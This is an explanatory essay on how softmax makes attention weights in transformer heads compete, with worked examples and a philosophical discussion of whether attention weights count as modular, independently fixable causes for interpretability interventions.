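# Softmax competition in attention and the modularity of transformer components

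## Attention heads, interventions and modularity

Almost every large language model in use is a transformer, a kind of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each head uses a function called softmax to divide a fixed total of attention among the words within its reach, so a larger share for one word leaves less for the others.

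Researchers studying how these models work often change or remove a single head, or a single word's share of the attention within a head, and measure the effect on the model's output. These experiments are easiest to interpret when the parts are modular, meaning roughly that one part can be altered without altering how the others work. Attention shares don't fit this condition well because they add up to a fixed total, so changing one share changes at least one other.

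### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The network transforms these vectors step by step, then uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Each Llama layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

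Neither block overwrites the vectors. Each computes something from them and adds the result:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

Here $H_i$ holds the vectors that enter block $i$, one for each position, and $F_i$ is the block's computation. RMSNorm rescales every vector to a standard length before the block uses it. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the vectors at any depth as the sum of the original embeddings and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, call this sum the residual stream.

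Whatever one block adds stays in the stream until another block cancels it. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues traced very large values that an early block adds to a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. These values remain through the middle of the network until the 62nd of the model's 64 blocks removes them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. Components also affect one another through the stream. Every block takes its input from it, so a change to one head's output can reach all later blocks.

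### From scores to an output

A head starts from the normalised vector at each position and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position and the keys at that position and earlier ones settle how much attention each token receives. The values are what the head passes on. For one query $q$, with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, the computation has three steps:

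$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The score $s_j$ of key $j$ is the dot product of the query and that key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of both vectors. Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total to give the attention weights $a_j$, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output $o$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_j$.

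A language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so the causal mask adds minus infinity to their scores. Since $e$ to the power of minus infinity is zero, these tokens receive no weight and add nothing to the denominator. Llama also rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, which changes the scores but not the rest of the formula.

An attention block concatenates the outputs of its many heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and summing the products, so each head adds separately to the residual stream. The softmax makes attention weights sum to one separately for each head and query, so a key competes for weight only with the other keys in the same softmax.

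A hypothetical attention head with three keys can show the arithmetic. One key belongs to an attention sink, which is a token (usually the first in the text) that receives much attention but carries little information. The other two belong to tokens A and B. For simplicity, each value is a single number instead of a vector.

| Key | Score | $e$ to the score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
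|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Token A | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Token B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | | 10 | 1.0 | | 0.1 |

The output of this three-key head is 0.1. Because it is an average, it must lie between the lowest value, −2, and the highest, 1. The sink's value adds nothing to the output, but the sink's 6 is in the denominator of every weight, including those of A and B.

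### Intervening on a model

The sink in this example has the largest attention weight but contributes zero to the sum, which is one reason to be wary of inferring a head's function from its weights. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that pictures of attention patterns offer clues about which tokens matter, but are far too weak to support strong conclusions about how information flows through the network. They criticize probing on similar grounds. In probing, a researcher trains a separate classifier to detect some property, such as a word's part of speech, in the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude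 that the pond represents the word.

Finding out what a part of a system does requires an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a variable inside the system to a chosen value and sees what else changes. This differs from observing the variable at that value. For example, a barometer falls as a storm approaches because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

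The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a proper intervention as surgical. If someone changes A to learn its effect on B, any change in B must come about only through A. Drug trials guard against a familiar violation of this condition, since the act of giving a pill may help a patient whatever the pill contains. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned the idea into a procedure. He represents the system as a set of equations, each giving the mechanism that sets one variable. To intervene on a variable, he replaces its equation with one that sets it to a constant, while "keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed".

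Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply this framework to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*, where the equations are the steps of the network's computation. They point out that, unlike with weather, brains or economies, an experimenter can measure and manipulate every number in a network with perfect precision. The hard part is choosing which numbers to change and working out what the result means.

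Four interventions matter most for attention. Masking sets a key's score to minus infinity before softmax, so the remaining weights grow to sum to one. Zeroing sets an attention weight to zero after softmax and leaves the others unchanged. Patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. For example, a researcher might run a model on a sentence about France but copy in one head's output from a sentence about Italy. Freezing attention holds the attention weights at their values from the unmodified run while the experimenter changes something else.

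### Modularity and independent fixability

Pearl's procedure assumes that one can replace the equation for one variable and keep the other equations unchanged. This condition, called modularity, holds when someone can change the mechanism that sets one variable without changing the mechanisms that set the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such mechanisms autonomous, a term from econometrics.

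Modularity allows an intervention to change the values of other variables, as long as the mechanisms that produce those values stay the same. In a central heating system, for example, a thermostat controls the boiler, the boiler heats the water, and the radiators warm the rooms. If a plumber disconnects the thermostat and fixes the water at 50 degrees, the rooms may well get colder. But the radiators still turn hot water into warm air as they did before, and anyone who knew how they worked could predict the new room temperature.

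Philosophers dispute how widely the condition holds. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended a closely related principle, which says roughly that once a variable's direct causes are known, it is statistically independent of everything it does not affect. They argued that anyone who believes people can use causes to manipulate their effects is already committed to this principle. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argued that modularity often fails, and named Hausman, Woodward and Pearl among those who treat it or something near it as a universal feature of causal systems.

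Cartwright's main example is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. Bolts join the rack to the lever, so no cause acts on the rack alone, yet the lever surely causes the rack to move. Cartwright uses this example against a specific form of modularity, which requires every effect to have a cause of its own that can bring it to any value. Cartwright sets aside the form closer to Pearl's, which requires only that a similar system could exist with one law replaced and the others intact, but sees no reason to think such a system must always be possible. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) answered later criticism from Cartwright by reconstructing their central argument.

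A second condition, independent fixability, concerns the values of variables rather than mechanisms. A set of variables meets it when an experimenter could set each one to any value it can take, whatever values the others have at the time. Woodward proposes this in *Downward Causation and Levels* as a test of whether variables are distinct enough to stand in causal relations at all. A combination of values counts as impossible only if logic, mathematics, the meanings of words or the structure of the state space rules it out, so combinations prevented only by causal laws still count as possible.

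A variable for whether a person says hello and a variable for whether that person says hello loudly can't be set independently, because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. It would therefore be odd to claim that either one causes the other. The position and momentum of a particle can be set independently, even though momentum is defined in terms of the rate at which position changes.

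Variables can also be independently fixable while strongly influencing each other. In a nerve cell, the voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions flow through its channels, and the flow of ions in turn changes the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied this loop with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at whatever level the experimenter picks, regardless of what the channels do. Other interventions can alter the channels separately while the clamp is on. Woodward notes that this is enough to show that voltage and channel behaviour are distinct in the required sense.

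Suppose a foundation divides a fixed annual budget among a hospital, a school and a museum. A committee awards them 6, 3 and 1 points, and each receives its points divided by the total, so their shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the committee raises the museum to 11 points without changing the other scores, the museum's share rises to 55 percent, while the hospital's falls to 30 and the school's to 15. The committee can fix each score independently, but not each share, because the shares must add up to 100 percent. It cannot, for example, give the museum 55 percent and keep the hospital at 60.

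This matters for a standard way of identifying causes. On the interventionist account that Millière and Buckner borrow, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the system stays fixed. But the museum's share can't change while all the other shares stay fixed. The effect of increasing it is defined only once we specify where the extra money comes from, and different sources may have different effects. Taking the money from the hospital might lead to deaths, while taking it from the school would do another sort of damage.

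The three-key head has the same arithmetic as the foundation, with $e$ to the power of each score in place of the points. Whether that makes attention non-modular depends partly on whether the scores or the weights count as the variables. The difficulty also differs from the one in Cartwright's toaster, whose parts are bolted together, because an experimenter can overwrite any number in a transformer. But if the experimenter sets the three weights at will, they are generally no longer shares of one total. If a head's attention weights are such shares, what does an experiment on one key, or on one head, reveal about that part?

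## How softmax makes attention weights depend on one another

To interpret an experiment on one key, a researcher needs to know how far the other weights move when that key's score changes. The softmax formula gives an exact answer, because every score enters every weight through the shared denominator, written here as $Z$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$$

In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026) altered softmax's exponential and division separately in a small language model and found that the division is central to maintaining the model's performance. They compare the shared denominator to lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells suppress their neighbours.

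### How fast each weight moves

Taking the logarithm of a weight separates the key's own score from the total:

$$\log a_j = s_j - \log Z$$

If the score of some key $k$ rises slightly, $\log Z$ rises at the rate $e^{s_k}/Z$, which is just $a_k$. In the terms of *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017), softmax is the gradient of the log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. A key's own score therefore acts on its log-weight directly, at rate 1, and through $Z$, at rate $-a_j$. A competitor's score acts only through $Z$:

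$$\frac{\partial \log a_j}{\partial s_j} = 1 - a_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \log a_j}{\partial s_k} = -a_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

A small change in the logarithm of a weight corresponds to a percentage change in the weight. In the three-key head, where token A has weight 0.3, raising A's score by 0.01 increases its weight by about 0.7 percent and lowers the weights of the sink and B by about 0.3 percent each. The rate $-a_k$ doesn't depend on $j$, so all the competitors lose the same percentage, whatever their own scores.

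Multiplying these rates by $a_j$ gives the change in the weight itself. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) writes it as $a_j(\delta_{jk} - a_k)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same key and 0 otherwise. The full set of these rates is the Jacobian of softmax, which *Echo* (2026) gives in matrix form:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = \mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^\top$$

The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(a)$ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $aa^\top$ contains the product of every pair of weights. A diagonal entry of the Jacobian is therefore $a_j(1-a_j)$, and an entry off the diagonal is $-a_ja_k$. For the three-key head the entries are:

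| Rate of change in | per unit of sink's score | per unit of A's score | per unit of B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink's weight | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| A's weight | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| B's weight | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

As A's score rises, A gains weight at a rate of 0.21, of which 0.18 comes from the sink and 0.03 from B. Each column adds up to zero because the weights have a fixed total. Each row does too, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights. The table is also symmetric, so B's score affects A's weight as much as A's score affects B's weight.

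Edits to a prompt usually change many scores at once. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) states that if each score $s_k$ changes by a small amount $u_k$, the weight $a_k$ changes by $a_k(u_k - \bar{u})$, where $\bar{u}$ is the attention-weighted average of the changes. So a key gains weight only if the change in its score is greater than that average. Suppose A's exponential goes from 3 to 3.3 while B's goes from 1 to 3. A's score rises, but its weight falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

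A similar comparison with an average takes place during training. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* derives the gradient of the training loss with respect to a score as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = a_k(b_k - \bar{b})$$

where $b_k$ is the rate at which the loss would rise with extra weight on key $k$, and $\bar{b}$ is the attention-weighted average of these rates. Training pushes a key's score up if attending to it does less harm, or more good, than the average for that query. What a head learns about scoring one token thus depends on the other tokens in the training text.

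### Strong and weak competition

A key's effect on the other weights depends on its own weight. If a key has a weight of 0.001, raising its score by 0.1 lowers every other weight by about 0.01 percent, which an analyst can usually ignore. But a thousand keys with weights of 0.0005 together receive half the attention, so keys that are negligible individually may still matter as a group. A small weight can also become large. If B's score rose by 2.2, its exponential would go from 1 to about 9 and its weight from 0.1 to about 0.5.

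A small change to one key's score has the largest effect on the attention weights when that key holds about half the attention. If only that score changes, the absolute changes in all the weights add up at the rate $2a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the key's weight. This rate peaks at 0.5 when $a$ is 0.5. When one key has nearly all the attention, small changes in any score have almost no effect. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves more generally that the change in the weights is at most half the size of the change in the scores, measured in any $\ell_p$ norm. Its estimates for attention scores in GPT-2 and Qwen3 stayed below that limit. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves a limit that suits edits to many scores. The absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the gap between the largest and smallest score changes, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect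 the limit.

### One key against the rest

The Jacobian describes small changes, but if only one score varies there is a simple exact formula for changes of any size. It combines the competitors' exponentials into one number, whose logarithm is $L_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{L_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - L_j)}}, \qquad L_j = \log \sum_{m \neq j} e^{s_m}$$

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of $s_j - L_j$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A key gets half the attention when its score equals $L_j$. For token A, the competitors' exponentials add up to 7, so $L_j$ is 1.95. A's score of 1.10 is 0.85 lower, and the sigmoid of −0.85 is 0.3.

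Competitors affect A's weight only through $L_j$. Replacing the sink and B with a single competitor whose exponential is 7 would leave A's weight unchanged. Every exponential is positive, so adding any competitor, however irrelevant, raises $L_j$ and lowers A's weight.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the sigmoid form to improve a fast method for estimating the effects of patching. It is convenient to state in terms of odds. The odds of A against all its competitors are its exponential divided by theirs, or 3 to 7. Doubling A's exponential, which means raising its score by about 0.69, makes the odds 6 to 7:

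| Key | $e$ to the score, before | Weight before | $e$ to the score, after | Weight after | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 6 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.46 | −23% |
| Token A | 3 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.46 | +54% |
| Token B | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 | −23% |
| Sum | 10 | 1.00 | 13 | 1.00 | |

The sink's weight falls by about 0.14 and B's by about 0.02, but both fall by the same percentage, so the sink's weight is still six times B's.

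### What stays the same

The ratio of 6 to 1 survives because dividing one weight by another cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{a_j}{a_m} = e^{s_j - s_m}$$

The ratio of two keys' attention weights depends only on those two keys' scores. So if one key's score changes and the others stay fixed, the other keys gain or lose attention in proportion to the weights they already had. When key $j$'s weight goes from $a_j$ to $a_j'$, softmax multiplies every other key's weight by $(1-a_j')/(1-a_j)$.

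Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the computation needed to estimate the effect of replacing each key in a text of $T$ tokens. When one key is replaced, the weights on the other keys keep their proportions, so one number for each replaced key and query determines all the new weights. The computation therefore grows with $T^2$, whereas recomputing the whole softmax for each replaced key and query would make it grow with $T^3$.

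Because softmax redistributes attention proportionally, an experimenter who changes only one key's score can't choose which other keys lose attention when that key gains it. For example, raising A's score takes attention from both the sink and B. To take attention from the sink but not from B, the experimenter has to change another score as well or overwrite the weights directly.

### Luce's choice axiom

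In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the same property as an axiom about choice. Under his axiom, the odds of picking one item over another don't depend on what else is available. If every item has some chance of being picked, the axiom holds exactly when each item has a fixed positive value and its probability is that value divided by the sum of the values of all available items. In attention, these values are the exponentials of the scores.

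Greco (2026), in *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws*, uses the axiom to derive softmax attention from a statistical model of language, treating the query as choosing among the keys. Greco calls this the weakest form of competition the model can include. A simpler version only adds up contributions from pairs of tokens, so each key's weight doesn't depend on the other keys and there is no competition. Softmax falls between this simpler version and a rule under which a third key could change the odds between two others.

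The axiom isn't always a sensible requirement. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prism-1* that when a new option nearly duplicates an old one, it may be more reasonable for the new option to take its share mostly from the old one. Softmax can't do this. If token A appears twice with the same score, the exponentials are 6 for the sink, 3 for each copy of A and 1 for B. The sink's weight falls to 0.46 and B's to 0.08, just as they did when A's exponential doubled, and the two copies of A together get 0.46.

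Luce's result also requires each option's score to depend on that option alone. Teng and colleagues studied language models that choose from a list of options, such as tools or customer requests. The models usually read all the options together, and in that setting adding one irrelevant option shifted 2 to 10 percentage points of probability among the existing ones. The shift disappeared when the researchers stopped the options from attending to one another.

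Those results concern a model's final decisions, but the same condition applies to attention weights. Within one head, the query and keys exactly determine the ratio of two weights. However, inserting a token into the text lets later tokens attend to it, which changes their vectors and therefore their queries and keys in subsequent layers. The ratio between the weights of two original tokens can then change, even though softmax still satisfies the axiom at every step.

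### Shares and ratios in statistics

Statisticians call shares of a fixed total compositional data. Examples include the percentages of minerals in a rock and the hours of a day that people spend on different activities. As *Compositional data analysis* (2021) explains, each share depends on the other parts in the table, and the statistician John Aitchison's solution was to analyse the logarithms of ratios between parts. For attention weights, this log-ratio is the difference between two scores:

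$$\log\frac{a_j}{a_m} = s_j - s_m$$

In *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement*, Firth and Sammut (2023) give the corresponding equation for a general model of shares. They link it to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, economists' name for properties like Luce's.

Aitchison preferred ratios for practical reasons. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, describe how laboratories that can detect different sets of fatty acids report different proportions even for the acids they all detect, because each laboratory divides by a different total. Comparing attention weights across prompts carries the same risk. A token's weight might drop from 0.3 to 0.1 because the second prompt contains more tokens, even though the token's score is the same. The change in the total would not affect the log-ratio between that token's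 weight and the weight of another token present in both prompts.

Greenacre and Erb argue that ratios are optional when the data are complete, meaning that they cover every part of a fixed total. A day has 24 hours, so an extra hour of sleep leaves one hour less for everything else. They object to researchers who treat the resulting negative correlations as spurious. For a single query, a head's attention weights are complete in this sense, since they cover every token the head can read. Time use differs in that someone who sleeps an hour longer might take the whole hour from watching television, whereas raising one token's attention score lowers the weights of all the other tokens by the same proportion.

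The sink-to-B ratio is 6 to 1 whether those two tokens hold 70 percent of the attention or 7 percent. It is a good measure of how well the two keys match the query relative to each other, but not of how much either token contributes to the head's output, which depends on the weights themselves.

### A test in a vision-language model

Proportional redistribution follows from the formula, so an experiment can only test whether the other scores stay the same. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. Using 1,000 image–text pairs, they altered the 10% of each image that received the most attention, which roughly halved that region's average attention. They then measured where the attention went.

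The averages imply that attention to every other part of the image would have grown by about 32 percent if only the altered region's scores had changed. Attention to the next most attended tenth actually grew by 43 percent, and attention to the remaining four-fifths grew by 27 percent. The rule's prediction was correct in direction and roughly correct in size, but the next most attended areas gained more than predicted.

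There are at least two possible reasons. Kwak and colleagues measured attention at the model's 29th layer, by which point a change in one part of an image can have altered the vectors, and hence the scores, of other parts. They also averaged attention over all heads. Even if each head redistributes attention proportionally, the average need not change proportionally. For example, if the heads that focused on the altered region also tended to focus on the next most attended region, the latter would gain more than its proportional share in the average.

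They report a correlation of 0.41 between the predicted and actual changes in average attention over everything outside the altered region. This figure is hard to interpret. Since the weights sum to one, any attention the region loses must reappear outside it, so the predicted and actual changes should be identical. The separate correlations for the next most attended tenth (0.36) and for the rest of the image (0.70) are more informative.

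Kwak and colleagues also altered randomly chosen regions elsewhere in the images. The most attended region again lost attention, but mainly to the least attended areas. This could happen even under the proportional rule, if the alteration raised the scores of the patches it touched and so drew attention from everywhere else. Predicting which regions will gain attention when another loses it therefore requires knowing which scores changed.

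## Whether this dependence violates modularity

Softmax ties the weights together so tightly that a head's attention weights may seem unable to count as modular causes of its output. The argument has four steps:

1. An experimenter can change modular causes one at a time.
2. The attention weights for one query sum to one.
3. So no weight can change while all the others stay fixed.
4. So attention weights are not modular causes.

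Whether this works depends on two ambiguities. Changing causes "one at a time" could mean replacing the mechanism that sets one variable, which is modularity in Pearl's sense, or choosing each variable's value freely, which is independent fixability. That the weights sum to one could be part of the definition of an attention weight, or merely a result of how softmax computes it.

### Shares and multipliers

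Independent fixability requires that values which are possible individually also be possible in every combination. In the three-key head, the sink and token A can each have a weight of 0.6, given different scores, but if weights are shares of one total, they can't both have 0.6 at once. Dropping B's weight from the set of variables doesn't help, because the conflict is between the other two. Shares therefore fail the condition. The impossibility is mathematical, which Woodward counts as genuine, so on this reading the argument succeeds.

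"Attention weight" can also mean just the number that multiplies a value. After softmax has finished, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products, a step that works with any numbers. During a run, the computer stores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in separate places in memory, and an experimenter can overwrite any one of them. On this reading, the weights sum to one only because softmax causes them to. Obstacles that are only causal don't count under Woodward's condition, so weights meet it when understood as multipliers, though not when understood as shares.

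Zeroing treats weights as multipliers. Setting A's multiplier to zero leaves 0.6, 0 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7 rather than 1, so no scores could produce them. The model is therefore in a state it never reaches on its own. How much this matters depends on the multiplier. With a multiplier of zero, the head's output is −0.2, which it would also give if A's 0.3 went to the sink, whose value is zero. With a multiplier of 5, the output would be 4.8, although no average of these values can exceed 1.

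Someone who thinks of weights as shares faces the same problem as the foundation with its fixed budget. "Raise A's weight from 0.30 to 0.35" doesn't specify where the extra 0.05 comes from, and the output depends on the answer:

| Method | Sink's weight | A's weight | B's weight | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Raise A's score | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
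| Take 0.05 from the sink | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Take 0.05 from B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Overwrite A's multiplier | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.15 |

*Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) discusses a well-known example from the causal inference literature with a similar structure. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The effect of raising total cholesterol on the heart is undefined unless we specify which component rises. Ignoring this can lead to mistakes. If LDL caused one disease and HDL another, a standard causal search algorithm given data on the two diseases and total cholesterol, but not on the components, would wrongly identify the diseases as causes of total cholesterol.

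The comparison with attention is imperfect. Only the sum is problematic in the cholesterol case, whereas in attention the problem is with the individual weights, whose sum is constant. But Casini and colleagues also point out that a variable can be ill-defined in one set of variables and well-defined in another, and this is true of attention weights.

One could also defend shares as causes by rejecting the demand to hold all the other variables fixed. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, defends mental states as causes in this way. Some philosophers argue that mental states cause nothing because the underlying brain states already cause all the effects. Woodward replies that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed when one property depends non-causally on another. Likewise, it makes little sense to ask what A's share would do if every other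 share stayed the same. This reply answers the objection that shares cause nothing, but an experimenter who raises A's share still has to say which other shares shrink.

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) proposes that an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. By this standard, the correct way to change a weight depends on the effect being studied. A researcher who wants to know what would happen if A matched the query better should raise A's score, while one who wants to know how much A's value adds to the sum should change the multiplier on that value.

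### Scores as the variables

Many methods of causal inference give different results for the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward, 2015) assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. For attention, the obvious alternative to the weights is the scores.

For a single query, each score can take any value whatever the other scores are, so the scores are independently fixable and softmax is one mechanism with many inputs. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for an intervention on a cause is that it must not disturb any other causes of the effect, except those on the path from the cause to the effect. If the cause is A's share, redistribution violates this condition, because the changes in the sink's and B's shares affect the output by paths that don't go through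 A's share. But if the cause is A's score, redistribution is allowed, because those changes are on the path from the score to the output.

Causal abstraction, the framework Geiger and colleagues use to treat a network as a causal model, accommodates both views of the weights. They define a model as a set of variables, a range of values for each, and a mechanism for each that computes its value from the values of the variables. A setting assigns every variable a value from its range, in any combination. If a researcher treats the three weights as separate variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 is an allowed setting. The mechanisms guarantee that the weights sum to one, but a setting need not satisfy the mechanisms.

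A researcher who thinks of weights as shares can instead treat the whole list of weights as a single variable, whose possible values are the lists that sum to one. An intervention can then only replace one complete list with another, not set a single share. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a causal mechanism as a function from one subset of a model's variables to another, which would let softmax count as one mechanism with several outputs. Both models describe the same computation correctly.

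Modularity in Pearl's sense holds in both. With three separate weights, an experimenter can replace the equation for A's weight with a constant without changing the equations for the other two, which still divide by the old total of 10, including A's exponential. The same is true of any program that runs in steps, since one can overwrite the result of one step and let the rest run. So the exact equations of a transformer are modular in this sense, but this is almost guaranteed, and we learn little about attention from it.

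One drawback of scores is that adding the same amount to all of them leaves the weights unchanged, so raising A's score by 1 has the same effect on the weights as lowering every other score by 1. Measuring each score relative to the sink's removes this redundancy. The three-key head then has two variables, and each can still take any value.

A more serious worry is that scores can be set independently only within one softmax. A head with 128-dimensional queries and keys computes about $T^2/2$ scores for a text of $T$ tokens, but its queries and keys contain only $256T$ numbers. Once the text is a little over 500 tokens long, the scores outnumber these, so some combinations of scores cannot be produced by any queries and keys. If scores are by definition products of queries and keys, then the scores of a whole head fail independent fixability on long texts, just as shares do. An experimenter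 can still overwrite the scores, but that is the same defence that worked for multipliers.

Weights can also be well-behaved in the right company. The competitor mean of token A is the average of the competitors' values, weighted by their attention weights after rescaling these to sum to one. For A it is $(0.6 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-2))/0.7$, or about −0.29. If $c_A$ is this number, the output is

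$$o = a_A v_A + (1 - a_A)\,c_A$$

A's weight can take any value between 0 and 1 whatever the competitor mean is. Raising A's score changes A's weight but not the competitor mean, because the competitors' weights stay in the same proportions to one another. A's weight is therefore independently fixable when paired with the competitor mean, but not when grouped with the sink's and B's weights, much as one would expect from Casini and colleagues.

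Woodward describes a similar simplification in physics. Once the temperature of a gas is fixed, the speeds of individual molecules make almost no further difference to its pressure. Similarly, for a given value $v_A$, once A's weight and competitor mean are fixed, nothing else about the competitors affects the head's output. But each key has a different competitor mean, and calculating it requires knowing what the key competes against.

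### Telling four kinds of dependence apart

The result of an experiment on one part of a model can depend on other parts for at least four reasons. Only dependence by definition (as with shares of a total) violates independent fixability. We can test for it without an experiment by looking for values that each variable could take individually but that contradict one another when combined.

Interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Suppose an experimenter doubles the exponential of the sink's score in the three-key head, first with B's exponential at 1 and then with it at 5:

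| B's exponential | Output with sink's exponential at 6 | Output with sink's exponential at 12 | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.35 | +0.15 |

Extra attention to the sink moves the output toward the sink's value of zero, which lowers a positive output and raises a negative one. Whether a higher sink score raises or lowers the output therefore depends on B's score.

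This dependence doesn't violate modularity, because the same equation produces all four outputs. Anyone who knew the softmax formula and the three values could have filled in the table in advance. Pressing a car's accelerator has a different effect in first gear than in fifth, but changing gear doesn't alter how the pedal controls the engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a nonlinear system, the effect of a cause generally depends on the settings at which the other causes are held fixed. The test for interaction, used in the table, is to make the same change with the other causes held at two different settings and compare the effects. Modularity would fail only if setting B's score also altered the equation for something else, such as the sink's score, so that predictions from the original equations were wrong.

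Changing a head's output may also change the outputs of later layers, since their queries, keys and values all come from the residual stream. To measure this effect, an experimenter can repeat the intervention while holding the outputs of later components fixed at what they were in the unmodified run. Any difference between the two results comes from the later components' responses. Here too, the outputs change but the equations that produce them stay the same.

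Finally, an intervention may put the model in a state outside its normal range. To test for this, researchers can record internal values while the model reads ordinary text and check whether the altered values fall among them. Attention weights that sum to 0.7 fail this test because softmax weights always sum to 1. Combinations of values also need checking, because patching in a head's output from another text inserts a vector that the head does produce, but perhaps never together with the rest of what is in the residual stream.

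A result from outside the normal range still correctly describes what the network would do there, but it may not generalise to ordinary text. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends that researchers specify which inputs and interventions a claim covers. For example, they might test a simplified model of a network by swapping parts of the network's internal state between two inputs. Swapping each part with probability 0.1 tests whether the simplified model holds under mild disturbances, and swapping with probability 0.5 tests a much stronger claim.

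### Cartwright's objection

Cartwright would question whether any of this rescues modularity. The version she attacks requires each effect to have its own cause. Attention weights fail this requirement because every score affects every weight. Scores come somewhat closer to meeting it, since changing one key's vector changes only that key's score for a single query. But ordinary edits to a text rarely change just one key, and each key also affects the scores of every later query.

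An experimenter can overwrite one attention weight directly, but Cartwright's discussion of the toaster suggests why this may not save modularity. Someone might try to save modularity in the toaster by counting the bolts between lever and rack as an extra cause of the rack's movement. Cartwright objects that the bolts are part of what makes the toaster the kind of machine to which its causal laws apply, not a cause operating inside it. One could say the same of softmax's shared denominator. On that view, overwriting one weight is like removing the bolts, and the experimenter is studying a different machine.

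Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp is the best counterexample to the idea that an intervention must leave the circuit unchanged. The clamp stopped the nerve cell's channels from influencing the voltage, which made the cell a different circuit. Woodward still regards it as an exemplary intervention, because the voltage continued to influence the channels and the experimenters could measure that influence. By this standard, zeroing an attention weight is a good way to study how a head combines values, because the head still sums them as before, but a poor way to study how keys compete for attention, because it bypasses the competition.

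Cartwright also denies that experiments need surgical interventions. In drug trials, for example, researchers usually give a control group a placebo and subtract its effect, rather than look for a way to deliver the drug without the placebo effect. In general, researchers can measure a cause's effect by one route if they know how much the other routes contribute.

Attention suits this approach unusually well because its formula gives every contribution exactly. When an experimenter raises A's score until its weight reaches 0.35, the output rises by 0.064. Of this, 0.05 comes from the extra weight on A's value and 0.014 from the reduced weight on B's negative value. So a researcher can separate the effects even if Cartwright is right that attention weights aren't modular.

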